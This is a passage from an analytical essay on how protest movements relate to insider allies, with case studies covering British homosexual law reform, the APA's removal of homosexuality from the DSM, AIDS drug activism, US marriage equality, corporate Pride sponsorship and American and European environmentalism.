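Analyzing movements with allies separately from those without can make protest look useless even when it matters a great deal. In a hypothetical example, 100 causes have strong protest and 100 have none. Because protest attracts allies, 60 of the first group gain one, compared with 20 of the second. In both groups, half of the causes with an ally win and none of the others do. Protest therefore raises the number of wins from 10 to 30, but it appears to make no difference once causes are separated by whether they have an ally.

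| | Causes with an ally | Wins | Success rate with an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong protest** | 60 of 100 | 30 | 50% |
| **No protest** | 20 of 100 | 10 | 50% |

Protest has tripled the number of wins in this example, so the movement deserves most of the credit even though allies are necessary. A researcher who compares only causes with allies will find the same success rate in both rows and may wrongly conclude that protest adds nothing.

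Giugni's indirect-effect model is designed to detect this, and his American data give some support to its first step. More peace protest was followed by more statements for peace from politicians, and growth in the membership of movement organisations was followed by more supportive statements for all three movements. The data did not support the second step for the peace movement, because the statements were not followed by lower defence spending. Politicians may have been responding to the peace movement in the easiest way available to them.

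Supportive statements did not increase after ecology protests, so there is no sign that the American ecology movement gained its allies by demonstrating. It may still have gained them by other means or more slowly. Comparing protests with statements made a year later can detect a congressman's speech in response to a march, but not the influence of a student who marches in 1970 and joins a congressional staff in 1980.

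### Victories that do not last

Measuring outcomes soon after a protest also misses what happens to a victory later. *The Paradox of Victory* (Bert Useem and Jack Goldstone, 2022) distinguishes between beating the immediate target and achieving lasting success. It compares two similar student campaigns over race at American universities, both of which won concessions. One campaign had built broad support among the other groups with a stake in the university, and its gains lasted. The other had focused on the authorities it was protesting against, and the reaction to its victory left it mostly worse off.

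Two campaigns can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that researchers may have been looking for the effect of allies at the wrong stage. An outsider movement might force a concession by itself but need allies to defend it after the protests end, because opponents can try again the next year.

Nuclear policy shows that defending earlier gains doesn't always depend on insiders. The Swiss moratorium expired in 2000, and in 2003 voters refused to extend it. Italy's government decided to return to nuclear power two decades after the 1987 referendum, but Italians voted the plan down in 2011, a few months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan.

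## Insiders and outsiders in gay rights

Giugni's counts of protests and parliamentary seats can show that a movement had allies when policy changed, but not who persuaded whom. Case histories are better for that, and gay rights has five well-documented ones, involving Parliament, a medical association, the American drug agencies, the courts and large companies. In each case, the claim that the movement needed insider allies could mean that someone in authority took the final step, that allies acted before outside pressure was strong, or that the cause would have failed without insiders' help.

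### Law reform in England and Wales

Before 1967, sex between men was a crime in England and Wales even in private. The government unintentionally took the first step towards changing this in 1954, when the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, reluctantly set up a committee under Sir John Wolfenden. According to *Boofy's Bill* (Harvey, 1997), Maxwell-Fyfe assumed that the committee's report would silence the reformers. In 1957 the committee recommended legalising private acts between consenting men over 21. Parliament took ten years to act on this recommendation, though within two years it had acted on the committee's proposals about prostitution, which gave the police more power to arrest women on the street.

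The Homosexual Law Reform Society, founded in May 1958 to get that proposal into law, was an outsider group that used insider methods. It sent booklets to ministers, and its 1966 petition carried the names of 500 churchmen, scholars and other notables. The National Archives' *Sexual Offences Act* describes how heavily the Society relied on heterosexual allies, since few gay men could campaign openly while the law treated them as criminals. The Society was also poor, and its secretary, Antony Grey, recalled in a letter replying to Harvey that raising money was "a constant headache". The newspaper editor David Astor occasionally donated, but Grey was most grateful to him for a Saturday job at the *Observer*, which kept Grey solvent while he ran the Society.

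The Society could not supply legislators willing to put their names to a bill. Lord Arran, an eccentric newspaper columnist, introduced one in the House of Lords in 1965. Peers could support it without risking their seats because, as Arran put it, they had "no constituents but our own consciences". Two days after his bill won its first important vote, the Commons rejected an identical one. Humphry Berkeley, a Conservative MP, won a Commons majority for reform in February 1966, then lost his seat at the general election and blamed his support for the cause. He may have been wrong, since many Conservatives lost their seats that year, but other MPs could draw the same conclusion.

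Roy Jenkins, the Labour Home Secretary, failed to persuade the Cabinet to back reform but got it to allow some parliamentary time. He then had to find an MP to sponsor a bill. David Steel refused because he thought the subject would hurt him in Scotland, and took up abortion instead. Michael Foot also declined. Jenkins finally accepted Leo Abse, a Labour backbencher who had worked on the issue for years. He had passed over Abse until then because of an old grudge.

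The government called itself neutral but gave the bill considerable procedural help. At the second reading in December 1966, according to *Business of the House* in Hansard, Parliament's official record, Jenkins himself moved to give the bill two extra hours that evening and won by 194 votes to 84. In July 1967 the government's chief whip, John Silkin, moved to let the debate run to any hour and won by 180 to 59, according to Hansard. Opponents could still keep talking unless 100 MPs voted to stop them, so supporters had to keep that many colleagues in the building all night. The final vote came at 5.44 in the morning. IALS's *On this day 21 July 1967* (2021) puts it at 101 to 16, while other accounts give 99 to 14, apparently because they leave out the MPs who did the counting. Hansard (1967) records one opponent's complaint that Labour had made the bill its own by giving it time, and a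 supporter's reply that members of both parties had been rounding up votes.

There was almost no outside pressure through marches or boycotts, but MPs had majority public support on decriminalisation. In an October 1965 poll, 63 per cent disagreed that private homosexual acts should be criminal, although 93 per cent thought that homosexuals needed medical or psychiatric treatment.

Abse's speeches appealed to the second opinion as much as the first. He asked the Commons to consider how to reduce "the number of faulty males in the community". He later claimed that he didn't believe a word of this, but Jowett (2017), in *The Freudian motivation behind 1967's Sexual Offences Act*, thinks it is impossible to tell whether he did.

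The sponsors also decided which concessions to make. The Society criticised Abse for not consulting it on the drafting and for resisting changes, according to UK Parliament's *Leo Abse*. The Act excluded Scotland, Northern Ireland, the armed forces and, through a clause Abse himself proposed, the merchant navy. It set the age of consent at 21, compared with 16 for heterosexuals. In the Lords, Arran had accepted an amendment under which an act was not private if a third person was present. An opponent exaggerated when he said during the last debate that the bill would not prevent a single prosecution, but the National Archives' records show a huge increase in prosecutions from the mid-1970s.

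When the Lords passed the bill on 21 July 1967, Arran asked gay men to show their thanks by "comporting themselves quietly and with dignity". In the same speech, printed in Hansard (1967), he said that any "public flaunting" would make the sponsors regret what they had done. He had no means of enforcing this, and the Gay Liberation Front, founded in 1970, ignored it. This appalled Abse, who had expected gay men to integrate and complained that they were creating a ghetto for themselves.

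Of the five cases, this one best fits the claim that allies acted before outside pressure was strong. It also gives some support to the claim of dependence, because reform came later in the places the sponsors left out. Scotland did not change its law until 1980, and Northern Ireland did not until 1982, after a gay man had won a case at the European Court of Human Rights. Reform in England might have taken as long if Jenkins had not provided parliamentary time, though opinion there was probably more favourable. Neither delay suggests that reform would never have come.

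### The psychiatrists' vote

In the United States, gay men and lesbians faced a medical judgement as well as a legal one. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, the standard list of mental disorders, had classed homosexuality as a disorder since its first edition in 1952. *Out of DSM* explains that some early gay organisations accepted this because being called ill seemed better than being called immoral. They were even willing to work with psychiatrists who offered cures.

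After the Stonewall riots of 1969, in which patrons of a New York gay bar fought the police, younger activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. In 1970 they interrupted a talk by Nathaniel McConaghy on aversion treatment, which tried to make patients associate homosexual desire with something unpleasant, such as an electric shock. *The weight of harm* describes that protest as part of several years of activism aimed at psychology and psychiatry.

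The association already had gay members, but they had much to lose, so they met privately at conventions and called themselves the "GayPA". In 1972 one of them, John Fryer, spoke on a panel as "Dr H. Anonymous", wearing a mask and using a microphone that distorted his voice. He described what it was like to hide being gay from others in his profession.

Robert Spitzer, who sat on the committee responsible for the manual, became the most useful ally, although he was not sympathetic at first. According to Ronald Bayer's *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (1981), the standard history, Spitzer met activists in 1972 when they broke up a conference on behaviour therapy. He arranged for them to address his committee early the next year. They later took him to a GayPA gathering, where he saw how many respected colleagues were gay.

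Spitzer gave his colleagues an argument they could accept. According to *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, the committee asked what mental disorders had in common and concluded that they all regularly caused distress or were associated with a general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people were content and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself did not qualify as a disorder. The committee was not responding to new research. Psychiatrists had mostly ignored Alfred Kinsey's surveys from the 1940s, which found homosexual activity in the histories of 37 per cent of men. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* concludes that the protests, rather than any single discovery, set off the debate.

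The trustees removed homosexuality from the manual on 15 December 1973. Psychoanalysts who objected forced a vote of the whole membership, and in 1974 about 58 per cent of the 10,000 who voted supported the trustees. Outsiders helped win that vote too. Bayer reports that the National Gay Task Force drafted and paid for a letter urging members to uphold the decision. Prominent psychiatrists signed the letter, which did not mention the Task Force.

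The activists got less than they had asked for. Spitzer was careful not to say that homosexuality was as healthy as heterosexuality, and the association kept a diagnosis for people whose orientation distressed them. In 1980 it renamed this diagnosis "ego-dystonic homosexuality". *Using the Generic Model of Psychotherapy to Develop a Culturally-Sensitive Approach* dates the end of homosexuality as a diagnosis to 1987, when the association dropped that category.

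Outsiders clearly acted first in this case, which is evidence against a general rule that allies lead. The activists needed the support of some psychiatrists, because only psychiatrists could vote. They may not have needed Spitzer, since other senior psychiatrists, such as Judd Marmor, had already said that homosexuality was not an illness. Someone else might have drafted the proposal a few years later, but probably nobody would have drafted it in 1973 without the protests.

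### AIDS drugs

While the activists of 1970 wanted psychiatrists to leave them alone, people with AIDS in the late 1980s wanted the medical establishment to do more for them, and faster. When the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) formed in New York in March 1987, American doctors had only one approved drug against the virus, AZT. Getting a new drug approved normally took many years, longer than most patients could expect to live.

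In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and police arrested about 180 of them. Within days the agency announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening illnesses. But officials had already been working on these for months, partly because Vice-President George Bush had asked for them. Conservatives who disliked regulation also wanted quicker approvals. The protest may have hastened the announcement and made it harder to reverse, but the protesters did not face a united opposition.

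The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how some ACT UP members formed a Treatment and Data Committee and taught themselves virology, statistics and the rules for testing drugs. They proposed a "parallel track", through which patients who could not join a clinical trial would get the experimental drug while the trial went on. Anthony Fauci, who directed AIDS research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), endorsed the idea in 1989.

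AIDS activists also wanted a say in how researchers designed the trials. In May 1990 about a thousand people protested at the NIH campus, partly to demand this. By the end of that year the researchers who ran the government's AIDS trials had opened their meetings and given patients' representatives seats on their committees.

The activists needed credibility as well as anger to keep those seats, and Epstein argues that they gained it partly because the researchers needed patients. Many trials barred participants from taking other medicines so that any improvement could be attributed to the drug being tested. Desperate patients secretly took other medicines anyway, or shared their pills so that everyone got at least some of the real drug. As a result, a trial that looked rigorous could produce worthless data. Activists could explain to researchers why patients broke the rules and which rules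 they would follow.

The activists also took a side in an existing dispute among scientists. Some statisticians thought that trials should admit patients like those whom doctors actually treat, even if the results were messier. One of them, Susan Ellenberg of the NIH, read ACT UP's proposals and agreed with many of them. She and her colleagues invited the activists to meetings and lent them technical authority, and gained a constituency they had never had.

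Success divided ACT UP. The members who attended government committees spent more and more time with scientists, while others saw their own concerns, such as the neglect of women in AIDS research, lose priority. In 1991 some members proposed temporarily halting meetings with officials. Early in 1992 several leading treatment activists left to form the Treatment Action Group. The new group chose its members, whereas anyone could walk into an ACT UP meeting and vote.

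The two kinds of activist soon disagreed about policy as well. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group urged the FDA to require a larger trial before approving saquinavir, the first of a new class of AIDS drugs. Activists who had spent years demanding faster approval were furious. But a large European trial had reported in 1993 that early treatment with AZT brought no lasting benefit, which gave anyone good reason to want better evidence. The committee members' caution therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they had absorbed the outlook of the officials they sat with.

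Patients gained real advantages along with the seats, so this was not co-optation in Gamson's sense. It also doesn't fit the picture of a radical flank helping a separate moderate group, at least before 1992, because until then the people negotiating with Fauci often belonged to the organisation protesting outside his office. Outsiders moved first on the design of trials, but some officials were already moving towards faster approval. A less approachable director than Fauci could have delayed the changes, but he would still have faced patients sabotaging the trials.

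### Marriage equality

Same-sex marriage is the gay rights victory writers cite most often when arguing about insiders. Mark and Paul Engler, who write about protest movements, use it as their example of outsiders succeeding where insider politics fails. *When the Pillars Fall* compares a society's institutions to pillars holding up a roof. In the Englers' account, campaigners won over entertainers, clergy, lawyers and employers until the old consensus collapsed, and politicians were "the last to know".

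Most national politicians were slow to support same-sex marriage. In 1996 the Senate voted 85 to 14 for the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, and Joe Biden voted for it. As late as 2006 only one senator openly supported same-sex marriage. President Obama endorsed it in May 2012, three days after Biden did and after polls had begun to show majority support.

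The role of judges is harder to reconcile with the Englers' account, in which courts and legislators would follow once the movement had won over the public. The first important victories came from courts while the public was still opposed. Hawaii's supreme court ruled in 1993 that the state needed a compelling reason to refuse marriage licences to same-sex couples. Three years later, only 27 per cent of Americans supported same-sex marriage. Massachusetts's highest court legalised it in 2003, when there was still no national majority in favour.

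*Philanthropy’s Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis, 2018) gives a fuller account of who did what. Soskis wrote it for the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, using published histories and the campaigners' own reports. The Hawaii case began in 1990 with three couples. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Lambda Legal, the obvious organisations to ask for legal help, turned them down. A local lawyer took the case for half his usual fee, which the couples raised from small donors. National groups showed little interest in the case until the 1993 ruling. Most already had access and grants, and they feared that losing would set back everything else.

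Their fears were reasonable. By 2000, thirty states had passed laws against recognising same-sex marriages, and Hawaii's voters had amended their constitution to let the legislature overrule the court. In 2004, after the Massachusetts decision, voters in thirteen states wrote bans into their state constitutions. Litigation had made marriage a political issue, but in most places nobody was ready to defend a court victory.

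Sponsors became important at this stage. In 2001 the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, a California foundation, gave $2.5 million to help Evan Wolfson, a Lambda lawyer, set up Freedom to Marry. The fund had first offered $10 million if others would match it, but no other funders came forward. Soskis marks the $10 million figure as unconfirmed. In 2004 several foundations formed the Civil Marriage Collaborative to pool their grants. The software entrepreneur Tim Gill, who is gay, became the most influential individual donor.

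Early in 2005 a Gill Foundation official shut the leaders of the main gay organisations in a conference room in Denver and told them that nobody would leave without a plan. Under the plan that emerged that summer, the movement would seek a national ruling only after winning marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten, weaker forms of recognition in another ten and a change in public opinion in the remaining twenty.

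Nobody knows exactly what all this cost. Wolfson put private donations to the campaign at $120 million, but the members of the Collaborative claimed to have spent $153 million between them, and Soskis credits the Gill Foundation alone with more than $300 million. The estimates presumably differ in how much general work on gay rights they include. Freedom to Marry's own income is clearer, at nearly $60 million raised by 2015, three-quarters of it after 2010.

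In California in 2008, opponents of Proposition 8, a ban on same-sex marriage, raised $44 million against the other side's $39 million, but the ban passed with 52 per cent of the vote. Donors then paid for research into why voters resisted same-sex marriage. It suggested that arguments about rights and legal benefits did not persuade most people, because they thought of their own marriages in terms of love and commitment. Campaigners began to emphasise love and commitment instead, and often had parents and grandparents deliver the message.

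In November 2012, campaigners for same-sex marriage won all four state ballots, having outraised their opponents by $42 million to $11 million. It is uncertain how much the money contributed. In Maine, support rose from 47 to 53 per cent during eighteen months of campaigning, but it was also rising across the country. In Washington State, campaigners calculated that their publicity had added between one and three points. Moving three per cent of voters from one side to the other changes the margin by six points, and they won by more than seven, so even at the top of their estimate they would have won narrowly without the publicity.

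Maryland, the third of the four, had failed to meet Freedom to Marry's conditions for funding. The Human Rights Campaign, the largest gay rights organisation in the country, paid instead, and the popular governor put his own political organisation behind the measure. New York's legislature had legalised same-sex marriage the year before, after Governor Andrew Cuomo made it a priority and his staff worked directly with the campaigners. Paul Singer, a hedge-fund billionaire, brought in other Wall Street donors. In both states, traditional insider politics helped win same-sex marriage.

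Sponsors and established groups could also be too cautious. In 2009 the political consultant Chad Griffin planned a federal lawsuit against Proposition 8. Nine major gay rights groups publicly opposed any such suit, and Gill called the plan naive at a fundraising event. Griffin found other donors in Hollywood, who initially put up between $3 million and $5 million. In the same year Edith Windsor, a widow, was facing a large tax bill because the federal government did not recognise her marriage. Leading organisations told her it was the wrong time to sue. A private lawyer took her case without charge, and the ACLU joined later.

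Both cases reached the Supreme Court in 2013. Griffin's restored same-sex marriage in California on a technicality, and Windsor's struck down the central part of the Defense of Marriage Act. Twelve states had legalised same-sex marriage by that spring. By the time the court took up the question for the whole country in 2015, the number had risen to 37, mostly because judges had applied the reasoning in Windsor's case. That June, the court ruled five to four for marriage equality.

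The cautious groups may have been mistaken, or the lawsuits may have succeeded because patient state campaigns had made them easier to win. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote both main opinions, referred to the states that had already acted. The two strategies ran at the same time, so the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

The campaign had drawbacks for people with other priorities. Many gay activists regarded marriage as a conservative institution and would have put workplace protections first. After 2010 the Collaborative halved the number of states it funded and required polling before it would pay, which left activists in unpromising states to find money elsewhere. The wealthy donors who shaped strategy were mostly white men, and different leaders might have chosen a different goal.

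Soskis thinks the campaign would probably not have succeeded so quickly without the money, but leaves open whether it would have won eventually. That seems right, and it means the campaign depended on funders for its speed. It did not depend on any particular funder, because campaigners whom one funder refused twice found another. The Hawaii case also began a decade before the first large grant for same-sex marriage, so the campaign was under way before the major funders joined it.

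The Englers' account is more compatible with this than their subtitle suggests. They mostly use "insider politics" to mean deals among senators, presidents and lobbyists. But many of the people in their "pillars" were insider allies in the ordinary sense, working within institutions that the movement wanted to change. Psychologists testified that children of gay parents did well, and clergy performed weddings that their churches prohibited. The Englers show that national politicians did not lead, and say very little about the donors.

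### Companies that came and went

Employers were among those pillars. The Englers cite the law professor Michael Klarman's count of Fortune 500 companies offering health benefits to employees' same-sex partners, which rose from none in 1990 to 263 in 2006. Most working Americans get health insurance through their jobs, so these benefits were worth thousands of dollars a year to a couple. They also came well before most states recognised same-sex couples at all.

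The first push for partner benefits came from inside companies. The sociologist Nicole Raeburn studied large companies for *Changing Corporate America from Inside Out* (2004) and found that most early adopters had acted after their gay and lesbian employees organised and asked. These employee networks were institutional activists in the strict sense. They knew which executive decided on benefits and what a competitor had just announced. They learned to argue that fair treatment would help the company recruit and keep good staff, and they could point out that few people would enrol.

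Outsiders added a different kind of pressure. In 1997 San Francisco began requiring companies with city contracts to treat employees' unmarried partners like spouses, and thousands of employers complied. The Human Rights Campaign began publishing scores for large companies in 2002. Thirteen companies got full marks in the first year, and 765 did in the edition published in January 2025.

Partner benefits therefore support the claim that allies acted before outside pressure was strong, though these allies were part of the movement, like the feminists Banaszak found working in the federal government. The San Francisco ordinance counts against the claim that success depends strictly on insiders, since it led companies with no active employee network to offer benefits. The employees' method also had a drawback, because an argument from profit is weaker once executives decide that supporting gay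 rights costs more than it brings in.

That began to happen in 2023, when conservatives boycotted Bud Light over a promotion with a transgender influencer and its sales fell sharply. The following year Tractor Supply, Ford and several other companies stopped submitting data to the Human Rights Campaign, most of them under pressure from the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to look for large companies whose diversity programmes they could treat as illegal discrimination. In a survey that spring by the consultancy Gravity Research, 39 per cent of executives said they planned to reduce their public involvement in annual Pride celebrations.

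Pride organisers immediately lost corporate funding. In 2025, New York's organisers said that about a quarter of their corporate donors had cancelled or reduced their support, leaving a gap of $750,000. Anheuser-Busch, the brewer with its American headquarters in St Louis, ended about thirty years of support for that city's festival, leaving it $150,000 short. According to press reports, participation by Fortune 500 companies in the Human Rights Campaign's 2026 index fell by roughly two-thirds.

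Companies' retreat from supporting gay rights has so far been clearest in what they do in public. A company can easily refuse to fill in a questionnaire or drop a parade sponsorship, whereas cutting health insurance or other benefits for married gay employees would upset its own staff and invite lawsuits. Gay rights organisations could therefore lose money and visible endorsements even where the workplace gains of the 1990s survive.

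Having many corporate sponsors protects a festival less if they are likely to leave together. If a festival has ten sponsors, each providing a tenth of its income and each with a 20 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, it has only about a 3 per cent chance of losing half its income or more when they decide independently, but a 20 per cent chance of losing everything when they all respond to the same threat. Companies that fear the same president and the same boycotts are closer to leaving together than to deciding independently, and organisers can do little to change that.

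Supporters who give for other reasons are a better safeguard. In January 2025 the organisers of Twin Cities Pride in Minnesota dropped Target, the Minneapolis-based retailer, as a sponsor because it had cut back its diversity programmes. They appealed to the public and within days raised more than the roughly $50,000 Target had been expected to give. A festival that needs millions of dollars would find this much harder, and an appeal that succeeds during a dispute may not work again the following year.

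## Insiders and outsiders in environmentalism

Senator Gaylord Nelson, a Wisconsin Democrat, proposed the first Earth Day, the national day of protest and teaching about pollution held on 22 April 1970. Elected in 1962, he used his first Senate speech to call for a nationwide programme to save America's natural resources, according to the U.S. Senate's *Gaylord Nelson Promotes the First Earth Day*. In 1963 he persuaded President Kennedy to make a conservation tour of eleven states, but the press took little notice. Despite his Senate seat and access to a president, Nelson could not get most of his colleagues to treat pollution as urgent.

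### A senator asks for pressure

In September 1969 Nelson suggested that colleges across the country hold teach-ins on the environment on the same day, as opponents of the Vietnam War had done. Nelson Earth Day, an online history of the event, explains that he hoped a grassroots outcry would show Washington how distressed Americans in every constituency were. In Kollman's terms, he wanted evidence of salience. He raised the idea in a speech in Seattle and, six days later, at a meeting of the United Auto Workers. The union, which was also worried about pollution inside the factories, became an early donor even though its members built the cars that caused much of the smog.

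So many people responded that Nelson's Senate staff could not cope, and he hired a few people in their twenties to help. They promoted the teach-in and printed a newsletter, but left local organisers to decide what to do. There were at least 12,000 events, most organised by teenagers and people in their twenties, according to the University at Buffalo's *Earth Day in 1970* (2020). In Albuquerque, about 300 people marched to a sewage plant behind a rider on horseback and a mariachi band, passing through one of the city's poorest neighbourhoods. About two-thirds of the members of Congress gave speeches that day. The usual estimate is that 20 million people took part.

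Adam Rome, the historian who wrote *The Genius of Earth Day* (2013), thinks the event worked because of how it was organised. In The Allegheny Front's *How a Rag-Tag Crew of Hippies, Housewives and Politicians Created Earth Day*, he says it joined the power of the Washington establishment to the creativity of thousands of local organisers. As a sponsor, Nelson supplied a date, publicity and respectability, and made little attempt to control what people did with them. Like Sonia Pressman at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, he was an insider who wanted outsiders to pressure his own institution.

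### How much concern came first

Nelson did not create public concern about pollution. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had made pesticides a national issue in 1962, and in 1969 Americans saw pictures of an oil spill off Santa Barbara and read about a river catching fire in Cleveland. In polls that Hazel Erskine collected in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1972, the share of Americans who considered air pollution a somewhat or very serious problem where they lived rose from 28 per cent in 1965 to 55 per cent in 1968 and 69 per cent in 1970. About two-thirds of that increase came before Nelson had proposed anything.

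Some of the legislation also came before Earth Day. In December 1969, Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Clean Water Act of 1972 and the Endangered Species Act of 1973 came after Earth Day. But Congress was due to renew an older clean air law in 1970 anyway, and President Nixon was competing for the environmental vote with Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent in the next election.

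Outside pressure probably had more effect on how strict the laws were. In May 1970 a team working for the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader published *Vanishing Air*, which accused Muskie, the Senate's leading advocate of pollution control, of being soft on industry. Muskie then produced a much tougher bill that required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent within about five years. The Senate passed it unanimously. That autumn, Environmental Action, a group that grew out of Earth Day's national staff, campaigned against a "Dirty Dozen" of congressmen with poor environmental records, and seven of them lost their seats.

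Allies in Congress acted before outside pressure was strong, but their achievements before 1970 were mostly weaker than those that came afterwards. This fits Giugni's joint-effect model, although his American figures start in 1975, after most of the major laws had passed.

### Ford's environmental lawyers

The Clean Air Act allowed private citizens to sue polluters, and to sue the EPA if it failed to do its duty, but few could afford to. In 1970 two groups of lawyers were looking for money to bring such cases. One was a group of students finishing at Yale Law School, and the other was a group of New York lawyers who had fought a planned power plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River. The Ford Foundation encouraged them to combine and provided the money to start the resulting organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). Ford also funded the Sierra Club Legal Defense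 Fund and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which scientists and a lawyer had founded in 1967 to sue over the pesticide DDT.

The Ford Foundation had reason to be careful with its public interest law grants. A 1969 tax law had restricted foundations' political spending, partly because Ford's earlier grants, including one to CORE in Cleveland, had angered members of Congress. The law barred foundations from paying for lobbying but let them pay for lawsuits. Ford asked a committee of former American Bar Association presidents to advise on the grants, and it expected each group it funded to have a board that reviewed cases before its lawyers filed them.

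The Internal Revenue Service also set conditions. In October 1970 it stopped granting tax exemptions to law groups of this kind, and the Ford Foundation could hardly fund them without the exemptions. After protests from Congress and from Nixon's own environmental officials, it reversed the decision within weeks and issued guidelines. The groups had to represent a broad public interest and give control of policy to a board that their staff lawyers did not dominate. They could not charge clients ordinary fees or encourage illegal acts, and they had to report on their cases every year.

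These conditions restricted the groups' methods much more than their targets. EDF's lawsuits helped bring about the federal ban on most uses of DDT in 1972. The NRDC held up offshore oil leases the same year, and in 1976 it obtained a settlement that forced the EPA to regulate dozens of toxic water pollutants. But the groups could not use Ford's money for lobbying, election campaigns or sit-ins, and a board of eminent lawyers was likely to prefer cases that other eminent lawyers would respect. Even if such a board never rejected a case, staff could guess which ones it would dislike and leave them out.

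Environmental litigation could begin without Ford, as it did at EDF. The NRDC might not have existed in the same form without Ford's support, and would almost certainly have grown more slowly. By the time Ford withdrew, around the end of the 1970s, both groups had recruited enough paying members by post to survive without it, though they asked most of these members for little more than money.

### Four countries, four kinds of access

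American environmentalists could lobby Congress, testify and sue. In *Green States and Social Movements* (2003), the political theorist John Dryzek and four colleagues asked what happens to a movement under other arrangements. They compared the United States, Norway, Germany and the United Kingdom from about 1970, each chosen to represent a different way of dealing with organised interests. They distinguished states that include such groups from states that exclude them, and active policies from passive ones.

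| | Type | How government treated environmentalists |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Passive inclusion | Let any group lobby, testify or sue, but did little to organise or fund them |
| **Norway** | Active inclusion | Funded groups and gave them seats on official committees |
| **Germany** | Passive exclusion | Until the 1980s, dealt mainly with business and unions and left other groups out |
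| **United Kingdom** | Active exclusion, under Margaret Thatcher | Deliberately reduced the influence of organised interests |

In this theory, the value of inclusion depends on what the movement wants. Every state must do certain things to survive, such as keep order, raise revenue, maintain economic growth and retain enough public consent to govern. If a movement's aims fit one of these needs, its representatives can change policy once they are inside the state. If they do not, inclusion becomes co-optation. Dryzek, Hunold and colleagues (2002), in *Environmental Transformation of the State*, give two earlier examples of movements that were included on good terms. The rising middle class wanted what states needed for economic growth, and organised workers later gained the welfare state because governments needed their consent.

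On this account, the United States led the world around 1970 because its government was losing public consent over Vietnam and race, and cleaning up rivers was a popular way to win some of it back. Once that crisis had passed, American environmentalists kept their access but had less effect. Norway then overtook the United States, and by the time of the study Germany had overtaken Norway.

In Norway, environmental groups received public money and sat on the committees that prepared policy. Some were close to being government projects, such as the Environmental Home Guard, which was founded in 1991 with state support and encouraged households to recycle and save energy. *The Perils of Political Inclusion*, by Hunold, Schlosberg and colleagues, argues that this kind of inclusion makes groups less like a social movement, because they moderate their demands and may need full-time staff, fund-raising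 specialists and an internal hierarchy. According to this argument, Norway's groups influenced policies the government was willing to consider, but there was little independent movement to demand anything else.

German environmentalists, by contrast, spent the 1970s outside government. They occupied the sites of planned nuclear plants, set up their own research institutes and in 1980 founded a national Green party. When the Greens entered the federal government in 1998, they had the support of a movement, and within a few years Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Dryzek and his colleagues concluded that a state is most likely to turn green if the movement both confronts it and works with it.

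The comparison has only one country for each type of access, though, so it cannot separate the effect of access from other differences between the countries. Germany had a large antinuclear movement partly because it was building nuclear plants. Norway got almost all its electricity from hydropower and never built a commercial reactor, so an antinuclear movement had no nuclear plants to occupy. Norwegians did confront the state when they had a reason to. In January 1981, police removed hundreds of people who had blocked work on a dam on the Alta river, in Sámi territory. The dam was built, but the conflict helped the Sámi win their own elected parliament in 1989.

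It is also not obvious that Norway's policies suffered. The country introduced a carbon tax in 1991, and by 2024 almost nine in ten new cars sold there were fully electric. Its support for electric cars owes something to a stunt in 1989, when the head of Bellona, an environmental group, and two members of the pop group a-ha imported an electric car and drove it through toll booths without paying, to demand better treatment for such vehicles. The government later exempted electric cars from tolls. Norway also remains a large exporter of oil and gas, which an independent movement might have opposed more strongly. But the United States has a much more independent movement and produces far more of both.

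Britain has since moved ahead of Germany in some respects. Dryzek and colleagues thought a green transformation of the state was most likely in Germany and least likely in the United States. Five years after their book came out, the British Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously, following a campaign led by Friends of the Earth. The Act made Britain the first country with a legally binding long-term target for cutting emissions. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, while Germany plans to burn coal until as late as 2038.

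In their study of London's environmental networks, Saunders and colleagues argue more generally that political institutions that stay much the same for twenty years cannot explain why relations between groups change, or why groups in the same country behave differently from one another. Under the same British legal system, the World Wide Fund for Nature avoided going to court because it disliked confrontation, Greenpeace doubted that environmental law was strict enough to be useful, and Friends of the Earth used a network of lawyers. Norway's arrangements may have encouraged its groups to become moderate, but the groups had some choice.

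### The climate bill of 2009

American groups made their largest attempt at an insider bargain over cap and trade, a way to limit greenhouse gases. Suppose two power plants emit 60 tonnes each, and the government issues each one permits for 50 tonnes. One plant can reduce emissions for $10 a tonne and the other for $50. If each cuts 10 tonnes, the total cost is $600. If the first cuts 20 tonnes and sells its spare permits to the second, emissions fall by the same amount for $200. If permits sell for $30 each, a plant that gets 50 of them free has received $1,500 worth of permits, money the government could have raised by auctioning them.

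The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), launched in January 2007, brought together the heads of more than two dozen large companies with EDF, the NRDC and several other environmental groups. Each member paid $100,000 a year and sent its chief executive to negotiate a detailed plan, including who would get free emissions permits. The environmentalists needed Republican votes, because Democrats from coal and oil states would oppose any limit on carbon, and they expected the companies to win those votes. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The Senate never voted on it, and the Democratic leader there, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill in July 2010.

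*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) gives the best-known explanation. Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, argues that the reformers prepared for a negotiation but also needed a movement. USCAP worked out the details while other organisations spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements about green jobs. The advertisements said little about the bill, and in May 2009 only 24 per cent of Americans told pollsters they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. That summer, conservative Tea Party activists packed local meetings held by Democratic congressmen, and the bill's supporters had no comparable network to send.

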